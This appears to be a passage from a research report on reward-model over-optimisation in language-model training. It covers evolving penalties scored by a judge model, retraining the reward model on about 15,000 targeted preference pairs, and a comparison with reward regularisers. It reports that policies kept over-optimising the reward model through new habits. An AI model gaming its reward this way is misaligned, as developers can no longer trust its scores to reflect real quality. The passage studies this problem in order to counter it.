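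Stopping the run without penalties at its best checkpoint would have recovered about three-quarters of the final difference on both tasks, but a developer would need the outside benchmark to find that checkpoint. The remaining quarter is harder to attribute to scale or excessive training, because the best checkpoint with penalties also beat the best one without them.

GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and scored the counselling responses on MindEval, so it may have favoured a policy that avoided habits it had criticised. However, when a different model, Kimi-K3, did the scoring, the final difference was slightly larger, at 0.52 instead of 0.43. About half of the improvement across MindEval's five categories came from the one that covers repetitive and formulaic language, and the other four each improved by between 0.19 and 0.35 points.

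Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the reward model itself. They made about 15,000 new preference pairs in which the rejected response showed at least one of the listed habits, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and trained the reward model again. Its accuracy on test pairs rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. A policy trained on the new reward model over-optimised it as before, mostly through different habits.

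The decline is a warning for any method that fixes a reward model once and then leaves it unchanged. Targeted pairs address known errors, while a penalty on uncertain rewards is meant to limit errors not yet found. The experiments did not include a regularised reward model, so they do not test whether BSR, BNRM or an ensemble would have delayed the decline.

The evolving penalties also use another language model's ratings of the responses, which the preference labels do not contain. BSR and the other penalties on reward models use only the original comparisons, so they may well achieve less. However, they add no work to policy training, while Dynalize has to run a judge on every response and can act only after an unwanted behaviour has appeared.

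The approaches could be combined, but the scale of the rewards would again matter. Each listed habit subtracts 0.5 from the reward, whatever the reward model's usual range, and Baldo and colleagues' version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation. If a regulariser halved all the reward differences, the 0.5 penalty would be twice as large relative to them. A developer who adds evolving penalties to a regularised reward would have to readjust the penalties' weight.
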